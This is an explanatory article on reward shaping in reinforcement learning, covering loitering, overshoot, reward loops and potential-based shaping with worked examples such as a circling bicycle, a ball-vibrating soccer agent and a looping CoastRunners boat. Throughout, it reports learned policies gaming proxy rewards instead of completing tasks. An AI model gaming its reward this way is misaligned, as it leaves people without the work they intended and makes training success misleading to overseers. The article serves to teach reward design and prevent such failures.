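# How dense shaped rewards are exploited: loitering, overshoot and edge-of-success behaviour in learned policies

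## What shaping rewards are and how a policy can collect them without doing the task

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the *agent*, learns a task by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the *reward*, and training changes its behaviour to increase the total reward. A *shaping reward* is an extra reward for apparent progress, which designers add because success itself may come too rarely for the agent to learn from. This often works well, but the agent can also collect the extra reward without finishing the task, and training may settle on that behaviour instead.

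### A robot arm and a marked point

Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated robot arm to bring its gripper to a marked point with two pillars in the way. The set-up is ordinary enough to illustrate the basic terms.

The *state* is the situation at one moment. Hao's agent receives it as nine numbers, three each for the gripper's position, the gripper's velocity and the mark's position. The pillars are deliberately left out. An *action* is what the agent does next, which here means moving the gripper by at most 5 cm. A *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions. Here the rule is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights. During training the policy acts partly at random, which is how the agent discovers anything new.

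An *episode* is one attempt at the task, and it can end in two ways. A *terminal state* ends it with no further reward; Hao's arm reaches one when the gripper comes within 3 cm of the mark. A *time limit* ends it after a fixed number of steps, here 100, wherever the arm is. In the lecture notes *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Lee (2026) explains why programmers should distinguish the two. After a terminal state, the algorithm should count future reward as zero. After a cutoff that exists only to limit data collection, it should add an estimate of the reward that would have followed. Code that confuses the two trains the arm on a slightly different task.

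What training tries to maximise is the *return*, the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

γ is the *discount factor*. Hao sets it to 0.99, so the bonus of 5 for reaching the mark is worth about 4.5 from ten steps away and about 1.8 from a hundred. *Part 1* of OpenAI's introductory course gives an intuitive reason for discounting, that cash now is better than cash later, and a mathematical one, that an infinite sum of rewards may not converge without it.

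Most experiments in this field use proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO alternates between running the current policy to collect a batch of experience and making several small updates that raise the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move an action's probability far from its old value in any one round.

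### Why success alone is hard to learn from

The simplest reward is given only for success. *Keeping Your Distance* (Trott, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) defines it as 1 when d ≤ δ and 0 otherwise, where d is the distance to the goal and δ is the tolerance. This is a *sparse reward*. It is easy to write and hard to get wrong, but an untrained policy moves the arm mostly at random, so in most episodes the gripper never comes within the tolerance and the return is zero. The algorithm learns by comparing actions that led to more reward with actions that led to less, so it learns nothing from a batch in which every episode returns zero.

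In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) give a rule of thumb for how many chance successes learning needs. Their reward was −1 on every step until success, which is no more informative than a reward of zero until the first success. They counted how often an untrained policy hit the target in 20,000 steps and found that the count was a good early indicator of whether learning would work. The count also depended heavily on the time limit, which determines how often a new attempt begins. They took ten hits as sufficient and set up tasks on four real robots accordingly, and the robots learned to act from camera images within two to three hours. Sparse rewards can therefore work, but they require a task that random actions sometimes solve.

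When it does not, designers turn to a *dense reward*, which gives informative feedback at most steps. The table below lists the usual reward terms for the arm. The last column gives the reward when the gripper moves from 20 cm to 15 cm away in a tenth of a second, calculated with distances in metres.

| Term | Formula | Pay for this step |
|---|---|---|
| Negative distance | −d (after the step) | −0.15 |
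| Reduction in distance | d (before) − d (after) | +0.05 |
| Speed towards the mark | the part of the gripper's velocity that points at the mark | +0.5 |
| Subgoal bonus | a fixed sum on first reaching a waypoint, say 1 at 10 cm | 0 |

Real reward functions combine these terms in different ways. Hao combines negative distance, a reward for any reduction in distance (with no matching penalty for moving away), the success bonus of 5, a penalty of 0.05 per step, and penalties for jerky motion and for hitting the pillars. *Reinforcement Learning for Solving Robotic Reaching Tasks in the Neurorobotics Platform* (2022) uses negative distance outside the tolerance and a flat 1 inside it. *Achieving Goals using Reward Shaping and Curriculum Learning* (2022), in which the arm moves boxes, combines negative squared distances with a one-time bonus for each subgoal. *Balance Between Efficient and Effective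 Learning* (2020) uses 1 − tanh(10d) for reaching, which rises from almost 0 at 30 cm to 0.24 at 10 cm and 0.62 at 4 cm. Its lifting task uses staged rewards of 1 for grasping the block and 2.25 for lifting it.

Negative distance and the tanh curve both rank positions by closeness to the target, but their opposite signs change the incentive to finish. Negative distance penalizes every step short of the target, so a policy can stop the penalties by finishing. The tanh curve gives a positive reward at every step, so if success ends the episode, a policy that finishes gives up any further reward.

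### A wrong optimum and a local optimum

A shaped reward can fail by having a *wrong optimum*, meaning that the policy with the highest return, the *optimal policy*, does not do the task. The best-known example is a boat-racing agent that went in circles hitting the same bonus blocks. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) attributes this behaviour to a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy.

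In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 reinforcement learning experts to train an agent in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's job was to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry, and it could eat only when it was not thirsty. Rewarding the agent for not being thirsty is therefore a sensible hint. But if the designer gives the same reward for being hungry and not thirsty as for being fed, the best policy is to go to the water and keep drinking. Of the experts, 53% wrote rewards whose optimal policy departed significantly from the task. Booth and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the experts grading each situation and action on its relative merits, whereas the algorithm adds the grades up. Staying by the water is better than wandering about thirsty, but an agent that does it for all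 200 steps fails the task.

In the other kind of failure, the optimal policy still does the task, but training can fail to find it. Trott and colleagues study a reward that pays 1 for ending the episode within the tolerance and −d for ending it anywhere else, so no policy can outscore one that reaches the goal. But if there is a wall between the gripper and the mark, the arm has to move away from the mark to get round it, and every small step in that direction lowers its reward. A policy that presses the gripper against the wall is a *local optimum*, meaning that no small change improves it, although a quite different policy would score higher. When Trott and colleagues trained an agent with PPO and this reward in a maze, it learned to run up one corridor and did not reach the goal in any of five runs. *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports a similar problem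 with robots, where a distance reward made learning to insert a key considerably worse but hardly affected a task with a ring.

The algorithm contributes to this. Methods like PPO follow a policy gradient, and Lee points out that this gradient is only a local direction of improvement, with no guarantee that it leads to the best policy overall. OpenAI's guide *Proximal Policy Optimization* warns that the policy usually becomes less random during training because the updates favour rewards it has already found. By the time the gripper is against the wall, the agent may have largely stopped trying anything else.

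Watching the arm does not always show whether the reward is wrong or training fell short. A better check is to score a successful run, perhaps one steered by a human, under the shaped reward. If the learned policy scores higher than that run, the reward is wrong. If the successful run scores higher, training failed to find a better-scoring policy, though some third policy might still score higher than both.

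Vasan and colleagues compared a dense reward with a reward of −1 per step on a two-jointed arm, using the soft actor-critic training algorithm. The dense reward was negative distance, plus 1 for every step with the fingertip inside the target. Policies learned fastest with the dense reward, but those trained on −1 per step ended up reaching the target about three times sooner on the easy version of the task and twice as soon on the hard one. On the hard version, they also earned more of the dense reward than the policies trained on it. The dense reward therefore ranked the better behaviour higher, but training on it failed to find that behaviour.

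Wrong optima and local optima need different remedies. Potential-based shaping, which rewards changes in a score of the state, protects against a wrong optimum under certain conditions. More exploration helps with a local optimum, but with a wrong optimum it may only help the agent find the loophole sooner.

### Loitering, overshoot and edge-of-success behaviour

*Loitering* means remaining in a rewarded state, often near the goal, instead of finishing. Suppose a designer gives the arm a reward of 1 − tanh(10d) per step, adds a bonus of 5 for coming within 3 cm, and ends the episode there. A gripper that hovers at 4 cm earns 0.62 per step, for a discounted total of about 39 over 100 steps with γ = 0.99. Going straight in earns at most 6. Hovering is the better policy under this reward, and improving the algorithm won't change that. Hao's reward avoids this problem because the distance and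 step penalties together subtract 0.09 per step at 4 cm, so the arm does better to finish.

*Overshoot* means reaching the target too fast to stop there, and so passing or hitting it. A reward term for speed towards the target gives less on every step once the arm begins to brake, and gives nothing for being still at the end. Dense rewards without a speed term can leave the same weakness. When Vasan and colleagues tested their dense-reward policies on a version of the task that counts success only if the fingertip arrives almost at rest, the policies struggled to slow down enough. An arm at rest inside the target would have collected the full dense reward, so a wrong optimum does not explain the difficulty, but the reward did not specifically encourage stopping.

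*Edge-of-success behaviour* means settling just outside the success condition, or meeting it only barely or for an instant. A gripper that comes within 2.9 cm of the mark, just inside the tolerance, collects the same bonus of 5 as one that lands on it. Hao documents a more harmful version with the pillars. The collision penalty is zero at any distance outside a pillar, whether 1 mm or 10 cm, while the step penalty discourages wide detours. Policies under this reward passed the pillars with an average minimum clearance of 9.6 mm. With pillars of the training radius, 30 mm, they reached the mark without a collision in 92.5% of episodes. The policies could not observe the radius, and this rate fell to 69.3% at 35 mm and 9.5% at 55 mm.

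Increasing the penalty mostly failed. When Hao raised it fifty-fold, only 2 of 10 training runs kept a collision-free success rate of at least 50% with the widest pillars. A penalty that starts 8 cm from the pillar's surface and grows as the gripper gets closer did work, raising clearance to 47.9 mm and success with the widest pillars to 89.4%. By design, this term changes the optimal policy, and the path becomes about 19% longer.

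### Specification gaming

Much of this is called *specification gaming*, which Krakovna and colleagues define as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of their examples, a robot arm was meant to stack a red block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. It flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. They blame the specification rather than the learning algorithm, which did what it was supposed to do.

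By this definition, the hovering gripper is gaming its reward, but the gripper stuck behind the wall is not, because it scores badly even by the literal objective. Better exploration should make local optima like this less of a problem. However, Krakovna and colleagues argue that a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss, so specifying the task correctly becomes more important as algorithms improve.

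The shaping terms that go wrong are usually reasonable *proxies*, quantities that normally go with the task. A gripper near the target is usually about to reach it, and an arm moving towards the target is usually making progress. Problems arise when a term is added up over a hundred steps, or when the reward leaves out a requirement nobody thought to specify, such as stopping.

An agent can exploit a shaped reward without intending to. Words such as "gaming" and "exploit" suggest an agent that understands the task and prefers to cheat, but Hao's policy is a function from nine numbers to three. If hovering is followed by higher returns, training makes hovering more probable, even if the policy has no representation of the task. Engineers can't detect the problem from the training curve, because the return rises for a hovering arm just as it would for a working one. Lee therefore advises them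 to track task success, constraint violations and each reward component separately from the total.

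## Rewards for progress that can be collected repeatedly

A hovering arm collects reward by staying in place, but a policy can also collect it by moving back and forth. If the reward function gives a bonus for getting closer to the goal and no penalty for moving away, the agent can approach, collect the bonus, retreat and approach again. A cycle of states that yields a net positive shaping reward each time round is called a *reward loop*.

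The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) give a small example. A bicycle can be at any of four positions in a row, with the goal beyond the right-hand end. Each move between positions gives a reward of −1, and moving into the goal gives 100. To encourage movement towards the goal, the designer adds 3 to the reward for each rightward move between positions. A move right then gives 2 and a move left still gives −1, so going right and back again gives a net reward of 1. Rewards are not discounted, so the total reward from repeating these two moves grows without limit and eventually exceeds the 100 for reaching the goal.

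With discounting, whether the best policy reaches the goal depends on γ. At γ = 0.99, looping right and left forever is worth about 51 and riding from the far left to the goal is worth about 103, so the best policy still finishes. At γ = 0.999, the loop is worth about 501 and the ride to the goal about 106, so the best policy loops. A designer who raises the discount factor to make the agent more far-sighted can therefore break a reward function that used to work.

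### The profit from a round trip

Most shaping rewards measure progress with a score, Φ, that is higher nearer the goal. A natural bonus is max(0, Φ(s′) − Φ(s)), where s and s′ are the states before and after an action. The bonus equals any rise in the score and is zero when the score falls.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, calculate what this bonus pays over a closed cycle, meaning any path that returns to its starting state. Φ ends where it began, so the rises and falls along the way must cancel. The total rise therefore equals the total fall, and each is half of all the up-and-down movement. The bonus counts only the rises, so over a cycle of L steps it comes to

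½ (|ΔΦ₁| + |ΔΦ₂| + … + |ΔΦ_L|),

where ΔΦ is the change in Φ on each step. This is positive unless Φ stays constant all the way round. Every cycle that goes nearer the goal and back again makes a profit, whatever its shape.

A real robot can earn reward even while standing still, because errors in the measured distance look like movement. If a sensor has independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 cm, a motionless robot appears to make about 0.56 cm of progress per reading, on average. The apparent retreats would cancel this out, but the bonus doesn't subtract them.

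Khabibullaev and Dandekar work through the numbers for a simulated agent in a 9 × 9 grid. The agent starts at (1, 1) and the goal is at (7, 7), a straight-line distance of √72, or about 8.5 cells. Their Φ is minus the current straight-line distance divided by 8.5, so it rises from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. One move changes the distance by at most one cell, and so changes Φ by at most 0.118. The agent moves only in the direction it faces, and turning round takes two actions. Shuttling to a neighbouring cell and back therefore takes six actions (forward, two turns, forward, two turns) and earns at most 0.118. Repeated for ever at γ = 0.99, it is worth

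0.118 / (1 − 0.99⁶) ≈ 2.0.

Reaching the goal earns 1 − 0.9 × (steps / 324), where 324 is the time limit. An agent that gets there in 20 steps receives 0.94, or about 0.78 when discounted to the start of the episode. It also collects slightly less than 1 in discounted progress bonuses on the way. The total is below 1.8, so shuttling back and forth can earn more. The time limit does little to prevent this, since at this discount factor only about 4% of the value of an endless loop comes after step 324.

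The figure of 2.0 applies only in the goal's own row or column, where a move can point straight at the goal. At the start, where the goal lies diagonally, the same shuttle earns about 0.08 a cycle, or 1.4 if repeated for ever, which is less than the agent would get for finishing. But the agent can earn more with a shuttle five moves long on a clear stretch of the goal's row, because it spends less of its time turning. Each cycle earns 0.59 in 14 actions, or about 4.4 if repeated for ever. An agent in the cell next to the goal would get at most about 1.1 for stepping in, so even there it does better to turn back and repeat the cycle. When Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained agents with this bonus, no agent learned the task in any of the 20 runs.

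The value of a short loop is approximately its average net reward per step divided by 1 − γ. The two-cell shuttle earns about 0.02 per step, so at γ = 0.99 it is worth about 2. Small bonuses are dangerous because a loop is worth about 100 times its net reward per step at γ = 0.99, and about 1,000 times at γ = 0.999.

### A bicycle, a soccer player, a Lego robot and a boat

The best-documented case is the simulated bicycle in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), where an agent was meant to learn to balance and ride to a goal at the same time. In the first experiments, the agent received a reward for riding closer to the goal but no penalty for riding away from it. It rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

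Suppose the reward was proportional to the metres gained on a distant goal. A bicycle riding a circle of 20 metres radius gets 40 metres closer on one side and 40 metres farther away on the other. Since only the approach is rewarded, each lap of about 126 metres earns the reward for 40 metres of progress. Riding straight at the goal would have earned about three times as much per metre for as long as the ride lasted, so the bonus alone may not explain the circles. Randløv and Alstrøm offer another reason, that a bicycle is physically very stable on circles of a certain radius. Circling would therefore be easy to keep up for an agent still learning to balance, and the reward did little to discourage it.

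Retellings of the bicycle example sometimes change the reward. In Parr's lecture slides, *Shaping* (2024), the designer adds a bonus for balancing, and the agent circles because turning towards the goal risks a fall. That could also happen, but it is a different fault. The agent gets a balancing bonus on every step the bicycle stays up, wherever it goes, so penalising movement away from the goal would not remove the fault.

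Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, reported a similar failure in robot soccer. A player must get to the ball before it can score, so the designers added a reward for touching it. In Parr's summary, the agent "vibrates" against the ball and never tries to score. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the agent as toggling between touching and not touching the ball. Neither account gives the size of the bonus, but it need not have been large. At γ = 0.99, touching the ball on every second step forever is worth about 50 times the bonus for one touch, so a bonus of 2% of the reward for a goal would make endless vibrating worth as much as scoring one goal immediately.

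*Lego Mindstorms Robots as a Platform for Teaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, 2004) describes the third case, a small Lego robot that ran a learning algorithm on board and was rewarded for staying on a marked path. The robot could go forward, left or right, but it found that alternating two of its combined movements made it zigzag slowly backwards. It drove up the first straight, zigzagged back and drove up it again, instead of following the path around the bends.

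This reward was the same on every stretch of path, whether or not the robot moved forward, and a straight is presumably easier to stay on than a bend. The obvious correction would have been to reward the robot for its position along the course, but its sensors were too limited to determine that. Vamplew instead added a reward for the forward action. This worked around the problem, but it rewarded the action whether or not it produced movement, so the robot would also earn the reward while spinning its wheels against an obstacle.

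The fourth case is an agent that played CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route but does not directly reward progress round the course. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race, and included the game in an internal benchmark. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players, and more than it could have scored by completing the course normally.

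Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind treat the targets as a shaping reward, and for the game's designers they are one, since they draw players along the route. But OpenAI's researchers did not add the targets. They used the game's existing score as a proxy for winning races, whereas the people training the bicycle, soccer and Lego robot agents wrote the faulty reward term themselves. The game's score had probably worked well enough for human players because most of them wanted to finish.

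A designer who has added a bonus to a task reward can remove the bonus and still have the task reward. The boat's reward had no separate term for finishing, so removing the reward for hitting targets would have left the agent nothing to learn from. OpenAI therefore proposed getting information about the task from human demonstrations, human feedback on the agent's behaviour, and experience of many similar games, from which an agent might infer that the goal of a race is to finish. OpenAI also warned that a reward inferred from other games could itself be wrong.

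### What the simple repairs fix

When the designer controls the reward, three repairs are common: a larger penalty per step, a bonus given only once, and a penalty for moving backward. The table applies each to Klassen's row of positions.

| Reward | Net reward for one move right and back |
|---|---|
| Cost of 1 per move, no bonus | −2 |
| Add 3 for every move right | +1 |
| Same bonus, but a cost of 2 per move | −1 |
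| Add 3 only on first reaching a position | −2 once the bonus is gone |
| Add 3 for a move right, subtract 3 for a move left | −2 |

A penalty per step is the easiest fix to add. A loop loses reward overall once the penalty exceeds the loop's average bonus per step, which is 1.5 in Klassen's example. His original reward already had a step penalty, but it was too small. The progress term for Hao's robot arm had the same one-sided form, but the arm moved at most 5 cm per step and the penalty was 0.05 per step. Moving to and fro would therefore lose reward unless the progress term gave more than about 2 per metre.

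The step penalty has to outweigh the reward from the best available loop, which the designer may not have found yet. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid, a penalty of 0.025 per step would make the two-cell shuttle a net loss, but the five-move shuttle would still be worth about 1.9, more than stepping into the goal from a neighbouring cell. A penalty of about 0.045 per step is needed to stop both.

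A step penalty this large starts to distort the task. One version of the grid contains a line of lava with a single opening, and stepping into the lava ends the episode with a reward of zero. An agent that searches for the opening until the time limit would accumulate about 4.3 in discounted step penalties. Unless it collects enough progress bonus along the way, it would do better to walk straight into the lava. Reaching the goal quickly still scores higher than stepping into the lava, but an agent that has never reached the goal has no experience of that higher score.

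In a task of fixed length, a per-step penalty doesn't change which policy scores best. A soccer match has a set duration, so every policy receives the same total penalty, and vibrating against the ball remains as attractive as before.

A designer can instead reward each milestone only once, which limits the total an agent can collect. In Klassen's row, an agent can collect three bonuses of 3, and after that only reaching the goal gives it more reward. The same idea works for continuous progress if the designer rewards the agent only when it gets closer to the goal than it has been so far in the episode. The agent can then collect no more than the difference between the best score and its starting score, however long it goes back and forth.

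This requires a memory. Two agents at the same waypoint face different futures if one has already collected the bonus, so the state should include a record of what the agent has reached. Klassen presents an example from Ng, Harada and Russell in which an agent must visit four numbered flags in order and then a goal. The state includes n, the number of flags collected, and the score is

Φ = −((5 − n − 0.5) / 5) × t,

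where t estimates how many steps it would take to reach the goal directly. For a given t, each new flag raises the score by t/5. Since n never goes down, walking back to an old flag does not earn that rise again.

Rewarding each milestone only once fails if the milestone can reset. In CoastRunners, the three targets in the lagoon reappear after being hit, so the boat can collect their rewards repeatedly instead of once each. A robot simulator that puts an object back after it falls could make a bonus available again in the same way, if the record of the bonus resets with the object.

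One-time bonuses can also lead the agent away from the goal, even without a loop. If visiting two waypoints leaves too little time to reach the goal, and their bonuses add up to more than the goal is worth, the best policy visits the waypoints. One-time bonuses also don't reward recovery from mistakes, so an arm that collects its bonus for reaching a block and then knocks the block away gets no second bonus for going back to it.

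Andre and Teller (1999), in *Evolving Team Darwin United*, developed a simulated soccer team by genetic programming, which keeps and recombines the better-scoring programs. Programs earned thousandths of a point for getting nearer the ball, hundredths for kicking it, tenths for keeping it in the opponents' half, and whole points for goals and the match result. Each item outweighed all the lesser ones together, so no amount of approaching or kicking the ball could be worth as much as a goal. The team placed in the middle of the rankings at RoboCup-98, with a win, a draw and a loss.

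That is a respectable result, although the entry did not include a comparison team without the small bonuses. The ranking also doesn't help until a team can score, because selection still depends on the lesser items and a team that crowds the ball ranks above one that does not. Genetic programming can act on a difference of a thousandth of a point because it compares whole scores. A policy-gradient method may have trouble detecting such a small signal once larger and noisier rewards arrive.

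Penalizing retreat addresses the loop directly. If the reward is Φ(s′) − Φ(s), with the negative values left in, the rises and falls cancel and every closed cycle sums to zero before discounting. Parr gives this property as the intuition behind safe shaping. Penalizing retreat also helps with the noisy sensor, since false retreats now offset false advances on average.

The penalty for undoing progress has to match the reward for making it. In *Does Learning Imply a Decrease in the Entropy of Behavior?* (2015), a simulated robot earned two points for turning left or right but only one for an about-face, to stop it from simply going back and forth. The about-face still earned a point, so this fix depends on the robot having a better option. Too large a penalty, on the other hand, discourages necessary detours. If retreating loses twice the reward that advancing the same distance earns, an arm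 that backs up 10 cm to get around a pillar and then regains that distance has a net loss equal to the reward for 10 cm of progress.

A penalty equal to the reward for progress can still discourage a necessary step. Suppose the soccer player gains a point when it touches the ball and loses that point when contact ends. Vibrating no longer earns a net reward, but every shot at goal now begins with the loss of a point. An agent can learn with training that scoring makes up for this loss, but until it has experienced that, it may learn to avoid the loss by keeping the ball at its feet.

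Discounting also leaves a small net gain. In the two-cell shuttle, the agent gains 0.118 on the way in and loses 0.118 three steps later, but discounting reduces that loss to 0.114. Repeated forever, the cycle yields about 0.06, compared with 2.0 when retreat carried no penalty. This is too little to compete with the goal reward here, but it grows with the scale of Φ. Multiplying Φ(s′) by γ before subtracting Φ(s) removes the incentive to keep cycling and gives the potential-based form that Ng, Harada and Russell analysed.

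## Potential-based shaping: what it guarantees and what it leaves open

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that a designer can add a reward of the form

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

without changing which policies are optimal. Φ can be any score of the state, even a misleading one, as long as γ is the discount factor in the agent's return and the designer handles the end of the episode correctly. Under these conditions, no reward loop can be worth more than doing the task. But the theorem is about the best policy and not about how training gets there. In one recent experiment, every agent learned a task from its sparse reward, while some agents with potential-based shaping never did.

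### Two proofs

The shorter proof adds up the shaping rewards along one episode. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, its discounted shaping rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it again. Every later state cancels in the same way, except the one where the episode stops. Over N steps the sum *telescopes* to

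γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The agent can't influence Φ(s₀), the score of the state it starts in. If the other term is zero, shaping adds −Φ(s₀) to the return of every policy, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

A step that achieves nothing can still earn a positive shaping reward. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid, Φ is −1 at the start and 0 at the goal. An agent that turns on the spot at the start gets 0.01 per step at γ = 0.99. If it did this forever, its discounted total would be 1, the same shaping reward it would get for walking to the goal.

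The longer proof, which Klassen sets out step by step, shows what happens to the value of each action. Let Q*(s, a) be the best expected return available after taking action a in state s. It satisfies the *Bellman equation*,

Q*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q*(s′, a′)],

where E averages over the possible next states and the maximum is over the next action a′. In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action after it. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the average:

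Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

With Q̂ written for Q* − Φ, this becomes

Q̂(s, a) = E[R + F + γ max Q̂(s′, a′)],

which is the Bellman equation of the shaped task. With γ below 1 and bounded rewards, that equation has only one bounded solution, so Q̂ gives the action values of the shaped task. Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), and the best action remains the best.

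The same identity holds for any policy, so a policy that is nearly optimal with shaping is nearly optimal without it. The identity also suggests setting Φ(s) to the best return available from s, usually written V*(s). Each optimal action then has an expected shaped reward of zero and every other action has a negative one, so the agent could judge an action by its immediate reward. Designers rarely know V*, but they can estimate it. In one of the 1999 experiments, each move in a grid gave a reward of −1 and went in the intended direction about 80% of the time, so Ng, Harada and Russell estimated V* as minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

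### In what sense the potential form is necessary

The 1999 paper also proves a converse. According to Ng, Harada and Russell, any other transformation, apart from rescaling the rewards, "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made" about the environment. So any shaping term that is not potential-based changes the optimal policy in at least one environment, though not necessarily in the one the designer cares about.

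Klassen's bonus for rightward moves is not potential-based, but it makes looping the best policy only when γ is high enough. A designer who knows enough about the environment can therefore safely use shaping that isn't potential-based. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. Potential-based shaping is useful when the designer can't rule out unforeseen loops.

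### What happens when the episode stops

The guarantee depends on the leftover term, γᴺΦ(s_N). *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two terminal states. The first has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a neighbouring state with potential 0, entering the first gives a total reward of 1,000γ and entering the second gives 100 + 10γ. The first scores higher whenever γ exceeds 10/99 (about 0.1), despite its lower task reward.

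The remedy is to set Φ to zero in every terminal state. Omitting the shaping reward on the final step, as Grześ had once suggested, is not enough, because the sum then stops one state earlier and still includes that state's potential. A policy can therefore still gain by finishing from a neighbouring state with high potential.

Grześ sets the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including at a time limit, which is correct if the task really ends there. If the limit only cuts off data collection, the algorithm should add an estimate of the reward that would have followed, as Lee advises. In the shaped task, that estimate is V(s_N) − Φ(s_N), where V is the policy's unshaped value. The −Φ(s_N) term cancels the potential left over from the shaping rewards, so the designer should keep the ordinary potential in this case.

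Code that keeps the potential but adds no estimate gives the agent γᴺΦ(s_N) for the state it is in when time runs out. The factor γᴺ is only about 0.04 after the 324 steps of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid, but it would be 0.37 after the 100 steps of Hao's arm task, enough to give a noticeable reward for waiting near the target.

In a task that never ends, the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) has to shrink to zero as N grows. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, ensures this by assuming that Φ is bounded. If Φ could grow without limit, an agent might raise it faster than γᴺ shrinks. Without discounting, Klassen's version of the theorem requires that every policy eventually reaches the end state and that Φ is zero there.

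### Shaping as a set of starting guesses

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that potential-based shaping in Q-learning has the same effect as changing the agent's initial value estimates. Q-learning keeps a table with one value estimate for each pair of state and action. After each step, it moves the entry for the previous state and the action taken there towards the reward received plus γ times the highest entry for the next state.

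Wiewiora compared two such learners. One receives the shaping reward and starts from a table Q₀. The other receives no shaping and starts from Q₀ + Φ(s). Given the same experience, the first correction is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q₀(s′, a′) − Q₀(s, a)

for both learners. For one, the potentials come from the reward, and for the other they come from the table. Since both tables change by the same amount, the next correction is also the same, and so on by induction. The tables always differ by Φ(s), which is equal for all actions in a state. Any rule that chooses actions by comparing their values will therefore behave identically in both learners.

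This helps explain the guarantee, since experience eventually overrides the starting values. It also shows how shaping can slow learning. Wiewiora cites earlier work on goal-reaching tasks, which found that when starting values are below the true ones, the time to first success can be exponential in the number of states and actions.

Even a perfect potential can fail if the agent's initial action values don't suit it. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, used the optimal value function V* as the potential in a 25 × 25 grid. The agent learned quickly when all action values started at 0, but did not converge within 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or −1. At 1, every untried action looks better than the optimal one, so the agent has to try them all. At −1, almost any action it has tried looks better than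 the untried ones, so it tends to repeat its early mistakes.

The proof assumes that the learner stores its estimates in a table. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming the same equivalence for neural networks, where changing the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others.

Designers may also want to improve Φ during training. Bahrpeyma describes a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko that allows this if the shaping reward is γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s), where the subscripts mark the version of Φ in use at each moment. The score added on arriving in a state then still cancels the score subtracted on leaving it.

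Algorithms that store old steps and learn from them again can break this pairing. If the code updates Φ(s′) in a stored step but leaves the old Φ(s), the terms no longer cancel. Recomputing both with the current Φ gives a valid shaping reward, but that reward changes at each update, and the theorem does not cover how well the algorithm learns from a changing reward.

### A test in two small grids

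A November 2026 study by Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested how much of the guarantee holds during training. It used two 9 × 9 tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid environments. In SimpleCrossing, a wall with one opening separates the agent from the goal. In LavaCrossing, a line of lava replaces the wall. The layout changes every episode. The agent has no memory and sees only a 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 patch of the grid from its own position.

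Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained 160 agents with PPO for 3 million steps each, ten per condition, and changed only the reward. One group received just the sparse task reward. Others also received potential-based shaping, with Φ based either on straight-line distance to the goal or on the number of steps along the shortest path around walls and lava. A control group received the one-way progress bonus, which rewards movement toward the goal but does not penalize movement away from it. They registered their main comparisons before running them.

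The main measure was the area under the success curve, which is roughly the average success rate over all of training. These are the results for LavaCrossing with the larger view. The last column covers the first 500,000 training steps.

| Reward | Area under success curve | Final success | Early episodes ending in lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse only | 0.56 | 76% | 22.5% |
| Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 61% | 53.3% |
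| Shortest-path potential | 0.84 | 93% | 28.9% |
| One-way progress bonus | 0.00 | 0% | 7.7% |

None of the 20 agents with the one-way bonus learned either task. They had the same distance information as the agents with the straight-line potential, and differed only in not losing reward for retreating. Their final policies looped in nearly every episode, which presumably also kept them out of the lava.

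The sparse-reward agents mostly failed because they explored too little. In a separate analysis of five runs, the agent never crossed the lava line in 88% of the episodes that ran out of time. The shortest-path potential helped with this problem because it leads through the opening. The evidence for its advantage over the sparse reward is borderline with the larger view (p = 0.0499) but stronger with the smaller one, where the areas were 0.79 and 0.44 (p = 0.007).

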